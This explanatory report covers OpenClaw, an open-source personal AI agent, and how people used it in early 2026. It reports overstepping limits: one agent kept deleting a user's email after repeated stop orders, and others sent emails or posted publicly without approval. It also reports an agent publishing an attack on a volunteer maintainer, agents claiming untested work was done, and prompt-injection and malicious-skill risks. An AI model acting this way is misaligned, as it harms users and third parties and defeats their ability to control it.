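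*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) puts OpenClaw at more than two million monthly active users as of March. No single company can count all of OpenClaw's users, because they choose between many companies' models. The project had about 250,000 GitHub stars at the time, so two million users would mean at least seven who hadn't starred it for every one who had. This is possible, since non-programmers rarely have GitHub accounts, but the figure needs better support.

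Security researchers count installations by scanning the internet for OpenClaw gateways that respond to outside connections. Ruan cites a count by the security firm SecurityScorecard of more than 135,000 such installations in 82 countries, while the hosting company's post mentions 30,000. These scans miss a Mac mini behind an ordinary home router, which is how a careful user would set one up. They also include abandoned test servers and count one person's three rented servers as three installations.

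The scans are still the best evidence that many people installed OpenClaw rather than only starring it on GitHub. They don't show the total number of installations, because nobody knows what share were exposed to the internet. Li and colleagues report more than 500,000 running installations and about 500,000 that anyone could reach from the internet. Both figures can be right only if almost every installation was exposed, so the first is probably also a count of exposed installations.

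Automated systems inflate npm download counts, so the counts are more useful for following changes over several months than for estimating how many people joined in January.

### Who wrote the code?

On 15 February, Willison reported that OpenClaw had reached 10,000 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) from 600 contributors. According to Fridman, Steinberger had made 6,600 commits in January, an average of about one every seven minutes. He was running four to ten coding agents at once, and told Fridman he could do more "if agents would be faster".

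The many other contributors therefore wrote a fairly small share of the early code. GitHub counts someone as a contributor after one accepted change, even if it only corrects a typo. The number of contributors rose to roughly 1,000 by early March, according to the hosting company's post, and Trendshift listed 2,390 in November.

In December, Steinberger accepted Shadow's code for connecting to Discord, although Li and colleagues write that he opened the project to contributions when he renamed it OpenClaw. The volume of contributions grew in late January. In his announcement, he described an "insane influx" of pull requests and issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. He had spent the previous few days adding maintainers and was trying to work out how to pay them, full-time if possible.

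Other programmers wrote their own versions of OpenClaw. Adela describes mimiclaw, which rebuilt the design in the programming language C for a $5 chip, and gitclaw, which runs an assistant inside GitHub and takes its instructions from comments. Neither adds to OpenClaw's contributor count. By late April, another rewrite, NanoClaw, had about 28,000 stars and 12,600 forks, more than twice as many forks per star as OpenClaw. People may have copied it so often because its short code was easier to change.

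### Prompt requests

Steinberger calls many of the pull requests he received "prompt requests", because the contributor had typically described a change to an agent, which then wrote the code. He told Fridman that many came from people who had never written software, and joked that it showed. But he called every first pull request "a win for our society", however bad the code was.

Vincent Koc, a maintainer, told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project accepted came from non-developers who "have a specific problem and a need". These contributors would have an agent prepare the change, then work with a maintainer to finish it. Another maintainer, Josh Lehman, said this was the first project he had seen where maintainers routinely corrected pull requests themselves. On most projects, maintainers would send them back with comments, which doesn't help much if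 the contributor can't read the code.

Steinberger also met people like this at a meetup he organised for people who programmed with agents, first called Claude Code Anonymous and later Agents Anonymous. One guest ran a design agency that had never had custom software. He now had about 25 small web services for his business, and told Steinberger he didn't know how they worked.

The same tools let experienced people send far too much. Lehman said some contributors opened hundreds of pull requests each, using "automated software factories" that searched the project for anything to fix. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 16,859 new pull requests (more than 540 a day) and 11,211 new issues in March, the busiest month for both. At five minutes each, reviewing the pull requests would have taken about 1,400 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly nine people.

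Some of this activity was dishonest. The project gave contributors badges showing how many of their pull requests it had accepted, and maintainers treated a high number as a reason to trust someone. According to Koc, people copied other contributors' pull requests and submitted them as their own to raise their count. Maintainers then had to work out which of several nearly identical submissions was the original. Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to advertise its product.

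Maintainers began to look for evidence that a person had thought about the change. Steinberger finds the contributor's conversation with the agent "incredibly valuable" because it shows how the idea developed. Screenshots can show that someone tested the result. He doesn't mind whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Maintainers also used their own agents to review what other people's agents had sent. According to Trendshift, the project was accepting about 500 pull requests a day by autumn, which would be hard without a lot of automated reviewing.

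### How people became maintainers

There was no formal route into the project. Koc said that Steinberger ignored him at first, so he turned to security to get Steinberger's attention. This worked, and Koc later became chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation. Brad Groux, who describes himself as "a Microsoft guy", looked for a way to connect the software to Microsoft Teams. Val Alexander joined the community's voice chat, noticed how many questions people were asking and started to help.

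These accounts come from an interview held about six months into the project with people who had stayed. They do suggest why so much attention could turn into a working team so quickly. OpenClaw connected to dozens of other products and had obvious security problems, so newcomers with very different skills could find something to do.

Some people also found it hard to stop working. Alexander described people who realised they could skip a night's sleep and finish what used to take them a week. Sally O'Malley, a maintainer who works at the software company Red Hat, said colleagues sometimes announced in the chat that they were going to "touch grass" for a few hours. Lehman, by contrast, had more time to play with his three small children because he left the work to agents.

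### Skills on ClawHub

The number of skills on ClawHub grew later than the number of stars. Willison wrote on 30 January that people were sharing thousands of skills. Weidener and colleagues counted 5,705 in early February. In a review from the same month, Adela gave a much lower figure, "over 3,000", and warned that many were spam, duplicates or malicious. The hosting company's post gives a figure of 13,729 for early March.

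The registry then grew quickly. Xiong and Zhang, who collected all of it several times, counted 33,399 skills on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June. Of the skills still listed in June, 63% dated from March and April. New pull requests also peaked in March, about six weeks after the record week for stars. Some delay makes sense, because people have to install OpenClaw and find a task for it before they have a skill worth sharing. But an agent can write a skill in a couple of minutes, as Viticci's did, so thousands of new skills need not represent much human work.

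By 22 June, ClawHub's counters showed 62.3 million skill downloads. The top tenth of skills accounted for 47% of them, while the median skill had 515 downloads.

That median may overstate how many people chose each skill. About 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had any comments. It would be odd if hundreds of people each chose a skill and none of them reacted. Scripts that copy or scan the entire registry could account for many of these downloads, and researchers who collect every skill to study them may add a few more.

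## What useful work did early users hand over?

The best evidence of what people used OpenClaw for in January and February 2026 is what they wrote about their own agents, because ClawHub's download counts don't show how people used the skills. Scientific American lists the common uses at the time as sending email, summarising inboxes, managing calendars, and booking flights and checking in for them.

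Most people who publish detailed accounts are enthusiasts with technical skills. AI with Allie's *The OpenClaw Explosion* (2026), a newsletter issue with more than 30 examples, warns that many came from "technical power users who understand the risks", or at least didn't worry about them. People who gave up during installation have much less reason to write about it. The published accounts are therefore good evidence of what OpenClaw could do for a capable user, but they don't reliably show how often it worked.

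### Booking a table for dinner

Brandon Wang's *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, written soon after Moltbook appeared, gives an unusually full account of everyday use. Wang's agent booked restaurants, among other jobs. It ran on a Mac mini at home, used Claude Opus 4.5 and took requests through a private Slack workspace.

Wang asks the agent for a table at a particular restaurant. The agent checks Wang's calendar and one shared with Wang's partner for evenings when both are free. It then opens Resy, a restaurant booking site, in an ordinary Chrome window on the Mac mini and logs in as Wang. If the site sends a login code by text message, the agent reads the code from Wang's messages. It clicks through the available times, compares them with the free evenings and suggests a few options in Slack. Wang confirms one, and the agent fills in Wang's usual preferences.

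If the restaurant charges for cancellations, the agent tells Wang the fee before booking, and asks Wang to confirm again if the booking isn't refundable. It also puts the cancellation deadline in the calendar event. Wang expected details like these to take months or years, but the agent got them right almost on the first try.

The agent probably saved Wang a few minutes per dinner by doing what Wang used to do by hand, though Wang doesn't give a figure. To save that time, it needed Wang's text messages, two calendars and a login. Wang had also let it log in to a bank account, and admits that in theory it could empty the account.

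### Texts, email and appointments

Wang found text messages a bigger problem than email, because email programs already offer reminders and show the calendar when someone types a date. Every 15 minutes, a script picked out the conversations in which Wang had sent a message since the last check, for the agent to read. If Wang had promised to review something "tomorrow", the agent put it in the calendar at a free time the next day. If Wang had offered someone a meeting slot, the agent reserved the time. Once the messages contained a time, a place and agreement from both sides, the agent drafted an invitation and asked whether to create it.

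Wang did not let the agent send text messages without approval and gave it no access to email. The newsletter writer sparkryai, in *24 Hours with OpenClaw*, was less cautious. On its first morning, sparkryai's agent sorted 15 consulting requests by fit and drafted a reply about a call, which sparkryai approved in 30 seconds. It also found a text from sparkryai's wife about a dental appointment, blocked out the time and texted her back.

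Claire Vo (2026), in *My 24 Hours with Clawdbot (aka Moltbot)*, describes testing the software on her calendar, a web app and some market research. Vo, a former engineer who hosts a podcast about AI, put it on a separate laptop. According to Lenny's Newsletter, a technology publication, she gave the agent its own user account and email address and a limited set of passwords. It asked for broad access to her Google account, including her email, contacts and files, but she let it only view her calendar. Even with these limits, when she asked it to email some podcast guests without saying she wanted a draft, it sent the emails immediately.

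### $4,200 off a car

In the most widely repeated success story, an agent bargained with car dealers. Willison names the buyer as AJ Stuyvenberg, who wrote about the purchase himself. Mason retells the story in some detail in *You Could Use AI to Negotiate Your Next Car Purchase*.

Stuyvenberg told the agent to research fair prices on Reddit, contact eight to ten dealers in his area, collect quotes and negotiate the best price. AI with Allie adds that he wanted a 2026 Hyundai Palisade, a large SUV, and that the agent had his Gmail account and phone number. It searched the dealers' stock online and filled in their contact forms. When quotes arrived by email, it sent them to competing dealers as PDFs. Some dealers tried to call or text, and Stuyvenberg and the agent politely steered them back to email. The deal they reached after three days saved him over $4,200, and he went to the showroom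 only to sign the paperwork.

The agent once emailed the wrong thread, and a human had to apologise. Retellings soon left this out, and by 5 March OpenClaw Hunt's *AI Car Negotiation Agent* (2026) stated that the developer "never sent a single email himself".

Neither Mason nor AI with Allie says which price the $4,200 discount was measured from. If it was the list price, some of the discount may have been available to anyone who asked. A patient buyer could also have sent the same emails, since showing one dealer another's written offer is an old tactic. But many people hate negotiating this way, and the agent could keep up ten conversations for three days.

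People could already pay for a similar service. CarEdge, an American company that helps people buy cars, launched an AI negotiator in July 2025, and its chief executive said it had more than 2,000 paying customers by September, according to Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025). Mason gives the price as $40 to $50 and the average saving as $1,500. Stuyvenberg saved almost three times as much, but one buyer's success isn't comparable with an average.

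Mason thinks a personal agent has an advantage over services like CarEdge because dealers recognise those services and change their tactics. The advantage may be overstated, because each CarEdge agent creates its own email address and phone number, which should make it harder for dealers to spot.

### Groceries, school meals and a wine cellar

OpenClaw's *Showcase*, a page of users' projects on the developers' site, has many shorter accounts. A user called marchattonhere handed over the weekly shop at Tesco, a British supermarket. The agent worked from a meal plan, added the regular items, booked a delivery slot and confirmed the order through the ordinary website. George5562 automated school meal bookings on ParentPay, a British payment site for schools. The agent clicked cells in the booking table by their screen position because this was more reliable.

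Other users asked for small programs. One, prades_maxime, wanted a skill for keeping track of a wine cellar. The agent asked for a sample of the data and a place to store it, then built and tested the skill. The cellar in the example had 962 bottles. Another user, davekiss, rebuilt a personal website without opening a laptop, by sending Telegram messages while watching Netflix. The agent moved 18 posts to a new system and changed the settings that direct the web address to the right server.

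The developers chose these examples and insist they are "not toy demos", but the descriptions are only a sentence or two long and rarely include what the user checked. For example, it's unclear from the Tesco entry whether anyone looked at the basket before the agent confirmed the order.

People were already using OpenClaw for errands about two weeks before the surge in GitHub stars. The showcase links to the original posts on X, and the ID numbers in those links encode the time of posting. They date the Tesco post to 9 January and the wine cellar post to 13 January.

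Some early users gave their agents home automation tasks. Viticci of MacStories had his agent control his Philips Hue lights and Sonos speaker, and it made him a virtual remote control for his LG television. In the showcase, signalgaining asked an agent with access to a roof camera to photograph the sky whenever it looked pretty, which required a judgment that an ordinary timer couldn't make.

### Briefings and things to watch

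Many users asked for a regular summary. In late January, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw email him a digest of relevant news at 5:30 every morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The 500 messages in the title came from his next experiment. Wang's agent sent a list of the next day's meetings at 8 p.m. and a daily summary of busy group chats that Wang had muted.

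Wang also had more than 30 price alerts. For a holiday rental at Lake Tahoe, Wang told the agent that "a pullout bed is OK" unless it was in the same room as another bed. After the agent had checked the listings once, Wang made the check a scheduled job. Each time, the agent looked through the photographs to see where the beds were. Wang had planned to let it read web pages only as text, which is safer, but then it could not have checked the photographs.

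On 19 February, *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) described a similar arrangement for longer jobs. The agent worked overnight on a small computer in the writer's office and sent a morning message covering what it had done, where it was stuck and what it needed from the writer.

### What the successful uses had in common

Wang divides work with AI into gathering information, improving it and acting on it. People mostly use chatbots to improve information, such as by rewriting a text they have pasted in. In personal errands there is little to improve, because the user already knows what needs to happen. The tedious part is finding the information in one place and entering it in another. This fits most of the examples well, including the car purchase, where the agent spent much of its time passing quotes from one dealer to the next.

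Users could also check the results of most of these tasks quickly. Wang could see whether a dinner was on the right evening, and asked for a screenshot when it wasn't clear what the agent was doing. Stuyvenberg could read the final price before he signed. Checking is harder when the agent has built something. One Reddit user, quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), added the rule "Verify before asserting" after an agent reported that an untested feature worked.

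The useful agents generally had access to something private. AI with Allie advises readers not to connect OpenClaw to any personal accounts, but following that advice would rule out much of the newsletter's own list, including the car purchase. Wang compares the agent to a human assistant abroad who has Wang's credit card details and the family's passport numbers and couldn't do the job without them. The comparison justifies giving an assistant access but fits the risks less well, as Wang recognises, because an agent can fall for prompt injection and make mistakes that a person wouldn't.

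Wang ended up wanting to give the agent more access because each new permission made it more useful. Wang still kept it on a separate machine, away from social networks, and gave it a starting web address for each browsing task.

### How long did it take to set up?

Reported setup times range from minutes to a whole working day. Newton of Platformer installed the software with one command and connected his email, calendar and several note and task apps in about ten minutes. Vo said on Lenny's Podcast that her first installation took eight hours. A Reddit user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* had it running within a day, but would probably have given up halfway without a guide.

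Another user in the same study wrote that they had failed three times and moved to a service called Run Lobster. The post may be an advertisement, because a second quotation promotes the same service in similar words.

Users still had work to do after installing the software. Newton found the installation easy and considered it the high point of his time with OpenClaw, then spent the rest of his week on one personalised morning briefing. Wang set up separate Slack channels to keep several conversations going, wrote safeguards against unapproved texts and corrected the agent whenever an unusual case broke a routine. Wang also had to keep starting new sessions because long conversations caused trouble. Sometimes the agent used a lot of time and tokens on something that a person would have abandoned.

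Tokens could be expensive. Viticci used 180 million of them in about a week. He told Gruber that they had cost around $560 and that far more were input than output. That is roughly $3 per million tokens. The bill covers all his experiments, not only the job that replaced his Zapier automation. Even so, he would have saved money that first week only if Zapier were very expensive.

### Would a simpler tool have done the job?

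In *A sane but bull case on Clawdbot / OpenClaw*, the Hacker News discussion of Wang's post, louiereederson asked why anyone needed an agent to prepare for the next day when they could open their calendar. The commenter also thought that photographing everything that goes in and out of a fridge sounded tedious, but Wang actually emptied a chest freezer every few months and photographed the contents instead of having someone write them down. The broader doubt about whether such tasks need an agent is reasonable, and Wang concedes part of it. Wang built some of these automations just to see what was possible, and wasn't convinced that the agent filled in forms better than a good autofill feature.

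Using an agent to control home lighting is easy to mock because Siri can already do it. In *It All Started With a Mac Mini*, a second-person story that may be fiction, a man shows his girlfriend that he can turn on the lights by messaging his agent. She turns them off with Siri, then asks what the Mac mini cost.

| Task | Simpler alternative | What OpenClaw added |
|---|---|---|
| Turning lights on and off | Siri | Very little |
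| Creating a to-do project after each newsletter | Zapier or a short script | Viticci could describe the job instead of programming it |
| Watching the price of one product | A price alert website | One message set it up |
| Bargaining for a car | CarEdge | The buyer chose the tactics |
| Finding a rental with suitable beds | Looking through the photos | It repeated the search every few hours |
| Noticing plans in text messages | Adding them to a calendar by hand | It caught plans that Wang might have forgotten |

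A script is enough when someone can write down the rule in advance. Viticci's to-do job needed no further judgement once the agent had set it up, because it only had to check a feed for a new issue, add one to the issue number and create a project. A simple rule can't catch the promises in text messages, because people make them in too many ways. Wang used a script to choose the conversations and a language model to interpret them.

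Existing products may also have been able to do more than the users realised. Wang wondered whether ChatGPT could already connect to Resy, but hadn't tried it and asked "why bother?" The developer Christoph Rumpel, writing the day after the final renaming, made a similar point about apps in general, suggesting that a conversation with an assistant might be enough for many purposes.

Users who already had good tools didn't always agree on whether OpenClaw was worth using. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* quotes a Reddit user who had n8n, a program for linking apps and automating tasks, and decided that the little OpenClaw added "just wasn't worth it". Wang, by contrast, was already paying for one app to follow flights and another to track parcels, but began asking the agent instead, because even opening an app to enter a tracking number had started to feel like unnecessary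 work.

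## What went wrong or turned strange?

The agent that bargained for Stuyvenberg's car emailed the wrong thread, and Vo's agent sent emails she might have wanted to read first. In February 2026 people described more serious mistakes, some affecting people who had never installed OpenClaw. Hardly anyone published an agent's full logs, so it is usually easier to tell what the agent did than why.

### Jack Luo's dating profile

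Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, signed up for OpenClaw because he wanted an assistant. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, he wanted to see what the agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. He then discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site called MoltMatch and was screening potential dates.

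Programmers built an experimental dating site for agents, Moltmatch.com, during the excitement over Moltbook. Nectar AI then made its own version, Moltmatch.xyz, where agents look for partners for their owners. Luo's profile described him as someone who builds AI tools for people as soon as they mention a problem and takes them out late at night to see the city. Luo, who had no matches yet, told AFP that he was looking for love but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

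Luo had authorised the agent to join sites but hadn't said which ones. MoltMatch was a site for agents, and its name closely resembled Moltbook's, so the agent could easily have counted it among the "other platforms". A human assistant would probably have asked first. AFP doesn't explain how the agent found MoltMatch, what it based the profile on or whether Luo had to approve the account.

The third "most wanted" profile on Moltmatch.xyz, under the name June Wu, used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and wanted the site to remove the profile. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos, because agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip.

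The headline mentions "surprise dating accounts", but the story documents only Luo's. June Wu reached third place with nine matches, so the site can't have been very busy.

### A fight with an insurer

One user's OpenClaw agent accidentally got Lemonade to reconsider his case. The user, who posts on X as Hormold, blamed the fight on "a wrong interpretation of my response" in a post that the project displays among OpenClaw's *Shoutouts*.

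The story of an agent's insurance dispute became more impressive in retellings. UNU Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes an agent that "filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial without being asked". In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li, citing a company blog, more cautiously writes only that an agent escalated a dispute and the insurer reopened an investigation.

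In his post, Hormold mentions an email but no legal argument. "Without being asked" is only partly right, because he had given some kind of response, which the agent misread. He may have complained about the refusal, and the agent may have taken this as permission to reply, but he doesn't say. He also doesn't quote the email, explain the claim or say whether Lemonade eventually paid. He ended with "Thanks, AI", and the project presents the post as praise, but an accidental argument with an insurer could just as easily have hurt his claim.

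### 500 messages and some early LinkedIn posts

Chris Boyd's agent had been emailing him a daily news digest when he gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law, it then sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Boyd called OpenClaw "half-baked" and "glued together haphazardly".

Boyd let the agent send messages by connecting it to iMessage, but he obviously didn't want 500 of them. It is unclear whether the language model chose to send them. A programming error that made the agent answer its own messages could have had the same result. Boyd's description of the software is consistent with such an error but doesn't identify the cause.

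A writer at the newsletter Founders Pack asked an agent called Valet to schedule a couple of harmless posts for 23 to 25 February, on a personal LinkedIn profile only. Valet published them immediately on every connected account. It had a key to a service that could post to all of them, so nothing outside the agent enforced the limit to one profile. The mistake was mostly embarrassing, because one of the posts was a test message that read "Testing automated posting via API".

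### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. On 22 February she wrote on X that OpenClaw had been deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Fortune (2026) reports that she became the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

Yue told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room for more. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

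Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. She ran to her Mac mini, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb".

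According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in her screenshots consists of that word alone. If the software recognised only the exact word, it would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation.

Of these cases, Yue's is the clearest example of an agent doing something its user had forbidden. Her explanation is plausible because, without the instruction to wait, the agent still had a list of what to keep and a task that involved deleting email, so it could have inferred that it should delete the rest. But her posts don't include the summary that supposedly left the instruction out.

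They also don't say whether she recovered the emails. Li calls the deletion irreversible, but the commands moved messages to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps those for 30 days.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone on X asked whether she had been testing the guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she answered "Rookie mistake tbh". She said weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. That inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so it couldn't have revealed the problem. Permissions would have been a safer way to enforce the rule. Vo had given her agent view-only access to her calendar, a restriction that would hold even if the agent lost part of the conversation.

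### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request with a small performance improvement. Shambaugh realised that an AI agent had sent it and closed the request. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, posted a link to a blog article about his "gatekeeping behavior" and told him, "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026).

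In the second of a series of posts on his blog, reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh explained that matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code contributions, to save its volunteers work. He had also written up this task for beginners, and had spent longer on the description than he would have spent making the change. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, whoever wrote it.

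The agent's article was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its article. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack up. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in a story that included quotations Shambaugh had never said or written. It retracted the story and admitted that AI had generated the quotations.

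### Did someone tell it to attack?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their explanation in a later post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the agent a "social experiment". They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source software, open pull requests, and blog frequently about its work. The agent also set up its own scheduled jobs to check for replies on GitHub. When it told the operator about a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

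The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator's only advice was "you should act more professional".

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included not backing down when right, championing free speech and "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, because getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to rewrite it over time, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared.

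Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are personal judgments, but he also lists the evidence against the explanation he favors.

The agent's GitHub activity makes a human impostor unlikely. Scott Shambaugh reports in an earlier post on The Shamblog that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. He also thought the agent researched and wrote its long posts too quickly for a person to have done it by hand.

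This evidence does much less to rule out an instruction from the operator, who could have sent one short message at the right moment. The SOUL.md file in the operator's statement largely matches one the agent had posted, but the operator could also publish on the agent's blog, so the match is weak confirmation. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do something like this unprompted, but noted that a user could easily tell it to.

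Someone created a cryptocurrency token called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News. That suggests a possible motive for a stunt, but Shambaugh thought opportunists unconnected to the agent had probably made the token.

Even if the operator's account is accurate, a person had told the agent to answer criticism without checking first. The operator also left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh thought the attack most likely resulted from both the operator's combative setup and the agent's own edits to its personality.

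### What security researchers warned about

None of these incidents seems to have involved a hacker, but security researchers also worried that people would deliberately turn an agent against its owner. Cisco's threat researchers called OpenClaw an "absolute nightmare", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026).

One concern was how much an agent could access. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, gave the example of an agent that uses a restaurant's booking page while it has access to a calendar full of personal information. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) explains that OpenClaw chooses which skills to use and how to combine them, so a small mistake in its permissions can have much larger effects.

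Prompt injection makes this access more dangerous. An agent that sorts email has to read messages from strangers, which might contain instructions to forward private files. The language model receives the stranger's text and the owner's request in the same form and may follow both. An attacker who can get text to the agent may therefore be able to misuse its access without the owner's password.

Attackers could also get in through skills, because users were installing instructions that no one may have checked. Cisco tested one that sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. Li mentions a review that found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub by February and more than 9,000 compromised installations. Both figures come from the blog of an AI security company.

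OpenClaw also had ordinary software flaws. According to UNU Campus Computing Centre, a flaw disclosed in January let attackers use a malicious link to steal a user's login token and run commands on the user's computer. Developers can repair a flaw like that, but as Goldman points out, they can't easily remove the risk of an agent acting on its own, since that autonomy is also what makes it appealing.

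Security Boulevard reports a consensus among experts that anyone who had to use OpenClaw should run it in an isolated environment with "throwaway" credentials. MJ Rathbun's operator had done much of this, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data, but it didn't protect Shambaugh because the agent could still publish on the internet.

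### The project's reply

Steinberger urged users to be extremely cautious and advised non-experts to avoid the software entirely, according to Pigman (2026) in *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media*. It was a free project that he had started for fun. "This is all vibe-coded," he said in Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*, meaning that AI had written the code from his descriptions. He doubted that any company would touch it.

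In TechFinitive's *Call it OpenClaw, call it Clawdpot*, he also thanked security researchers for their work on the project and said more improvements were coming.

Shadow, who had connected the software to Discord and was now a maintainer, warned more bluntly on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't work out how to use a command line, according to UNU Campus Computing Centre.

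This was sensible advice for beginners, but technical knowledge didn't prevent the accidents. Boyd is a software engineer, Luo studies computer science and Yue works on AI safety. All three could presumably run a command line, so they would have passed Shadow's test. Most early users had technical skills, so most of the early accidents would be expected to happen to people like them.

The project's own publicity also weakened the warnings, including Steinberger's advice to stay away. Its page of endorsements includes a post from a "total non technical beginner" who was still using the software at 2 a.m., and another from someone who gave an agent a credit card and reported that it "Works amazing". Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud also encouraged use by launching one-click installation, though Steinberger could hardly be blamed for what other companies did with free software.

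### Did the danger attract people?

Goldman wrote that OpenClaw had spent weeks showing "just how reckless AI agents can get" while gaining a devoted following. Ben Seri of Zafran Security told her that having no rules was "part of the game". Shea-Blymyer thought giving such systems more access made them more fun and interesting, but also more dangerous.

Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido Security whom Shambaugh quotes, went further and argued that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous". She says that without its claws it is just ChatGPT with extra steps. That is too strong, because Wang's agent was still useful even though it asked for confirmation before booking a restaurant. But Wang had also given it access to text messages and a bank login, and most of the popular uses needed some access that could do harm.

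The same access that worried the researchers may therefore have attracted people, even if they didn't want the danger. Stories about accidents also advertised what the software could do. Anyone who read about Yue's inbox learned that OpenClaw could work through a large mailbox very quickly, and some readers must have wanted their own cleared.

But the incidents came too late to explain the original surge. Bloomberg published Boyd's story on 4 February, the attack on Shambaugh followed a week later, and Yue lost her emails on 22 February. The surge in stars was over by the end of January, and the daily gain kept falling through February, even while Yue's story was in the news. The bad publicity may have brought in some curious people, but it didn't produce a second surge. Pigman reports that many people who tried the software quickly abandoned their experiments because of mistakes and breakdowns.

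## What do studies of users show?

Wang's restaurant bookings and Yue's deleted email show what an OpenClaw agent could do, but not how often users were pleased or disappointed. Researchers have tried to find out from Reddit posts, a survey and laboratory sessions. None of these studies had a random sample, because nobody has a list of OpenClaw users to draw one from.

### A million Reddit posts

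The largest study is *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, from September 2026. The researchers searched Reddit for posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that contained "openclaw", "clawdbot" or "moltbot". They collected 1,100,308, about 96% of which were comments.

Most of these were passing mentions, promotion or second-hand opinions. A language model filtered them out, leaving 187,479 first-person accounts of using OpenClaw or trying to. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each account with the main thing its author cared about, from a list of 21 "values" such as privacy, affordability and dependability. It also labelled which part of the agent the post concerned and any consequence for the author.

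This stage removed many first-person accounts. For example, "I am developing custom skills for clients" describes the poster's own use but not what the poster values. The final sample was 73,093 posts, or about one in 15 of those collected.

GPT-5 mini labelled a post "met" if the author described the thing they cared about as supported, and "not met" if they described it as undermined, threatened or missing. A post about finding a cheaper way to run the agent would be "met", and a post asking for a spending limit that didn't exist would be "not met". Someone who asked for that limit might still like OpenClaw very much, so the met rate doesn't quite measure satisfaction.

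Overall, 54.6% of posts were met. The researchers sorted the 21 values into six groups:

| What the author cared about | Researchers' name for the group | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing their own goals, well-being, peace of mind | Autonomous Operation | 77.3% |
| Seeing and approving what the agent did | Reviewability | 53.9% |
| Money, tokens and other resources | Affordable Operation | 47.9% |
| Whether the agent worked reliably and could be fixed | Dependable Operation | 46.9% |
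| What the agent could access, and who controlled that | Bounded Reach | 44.4% |
| Who was able to use it at all | Equitable Access | 42.8% |

The most common value was autonomy, which here means the user's freedom to pursue their goals, not the agent's freedom to act. It appeared in 19.9% of posts, and dependability appeared in 19.8%. People therefore wrote most often about what they could get done with OpenClaw and whether it would work the next time, and they were much happier with what they could get done than with how dependable it was.

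The researchers checked whether autonomy did well only because those posts were about parts of OpenClaw that people liked anyway. They calculated the rate each group would have had if its posts had matched the average for the same parts. The actual rate was well above this for autonomous operation (77.3% against 60.3%) and well below it for dependable operation (46.9% against 56.7%). The check is less useful for cost. The affordability group contained 96.1% of the posts about metering and billing, so the researchers were largely comparing that group with itself.

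The researchers also read 240 excerpts themselves. Pleased users often described saving time, rather than producing better work than they could have alone. "Giving OpenClaw a pair of hands has freed up my hands!" one wrote. Users with reliability problems often described an agent that stopped before doing anything. One had repeatedly approved a plan, but the agent "never actually transitions from 'planning' to 'doing'". Another warned that free models "don't always fail loudly" and might present unfinished work as complete.

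### Getting things done, and what it cost

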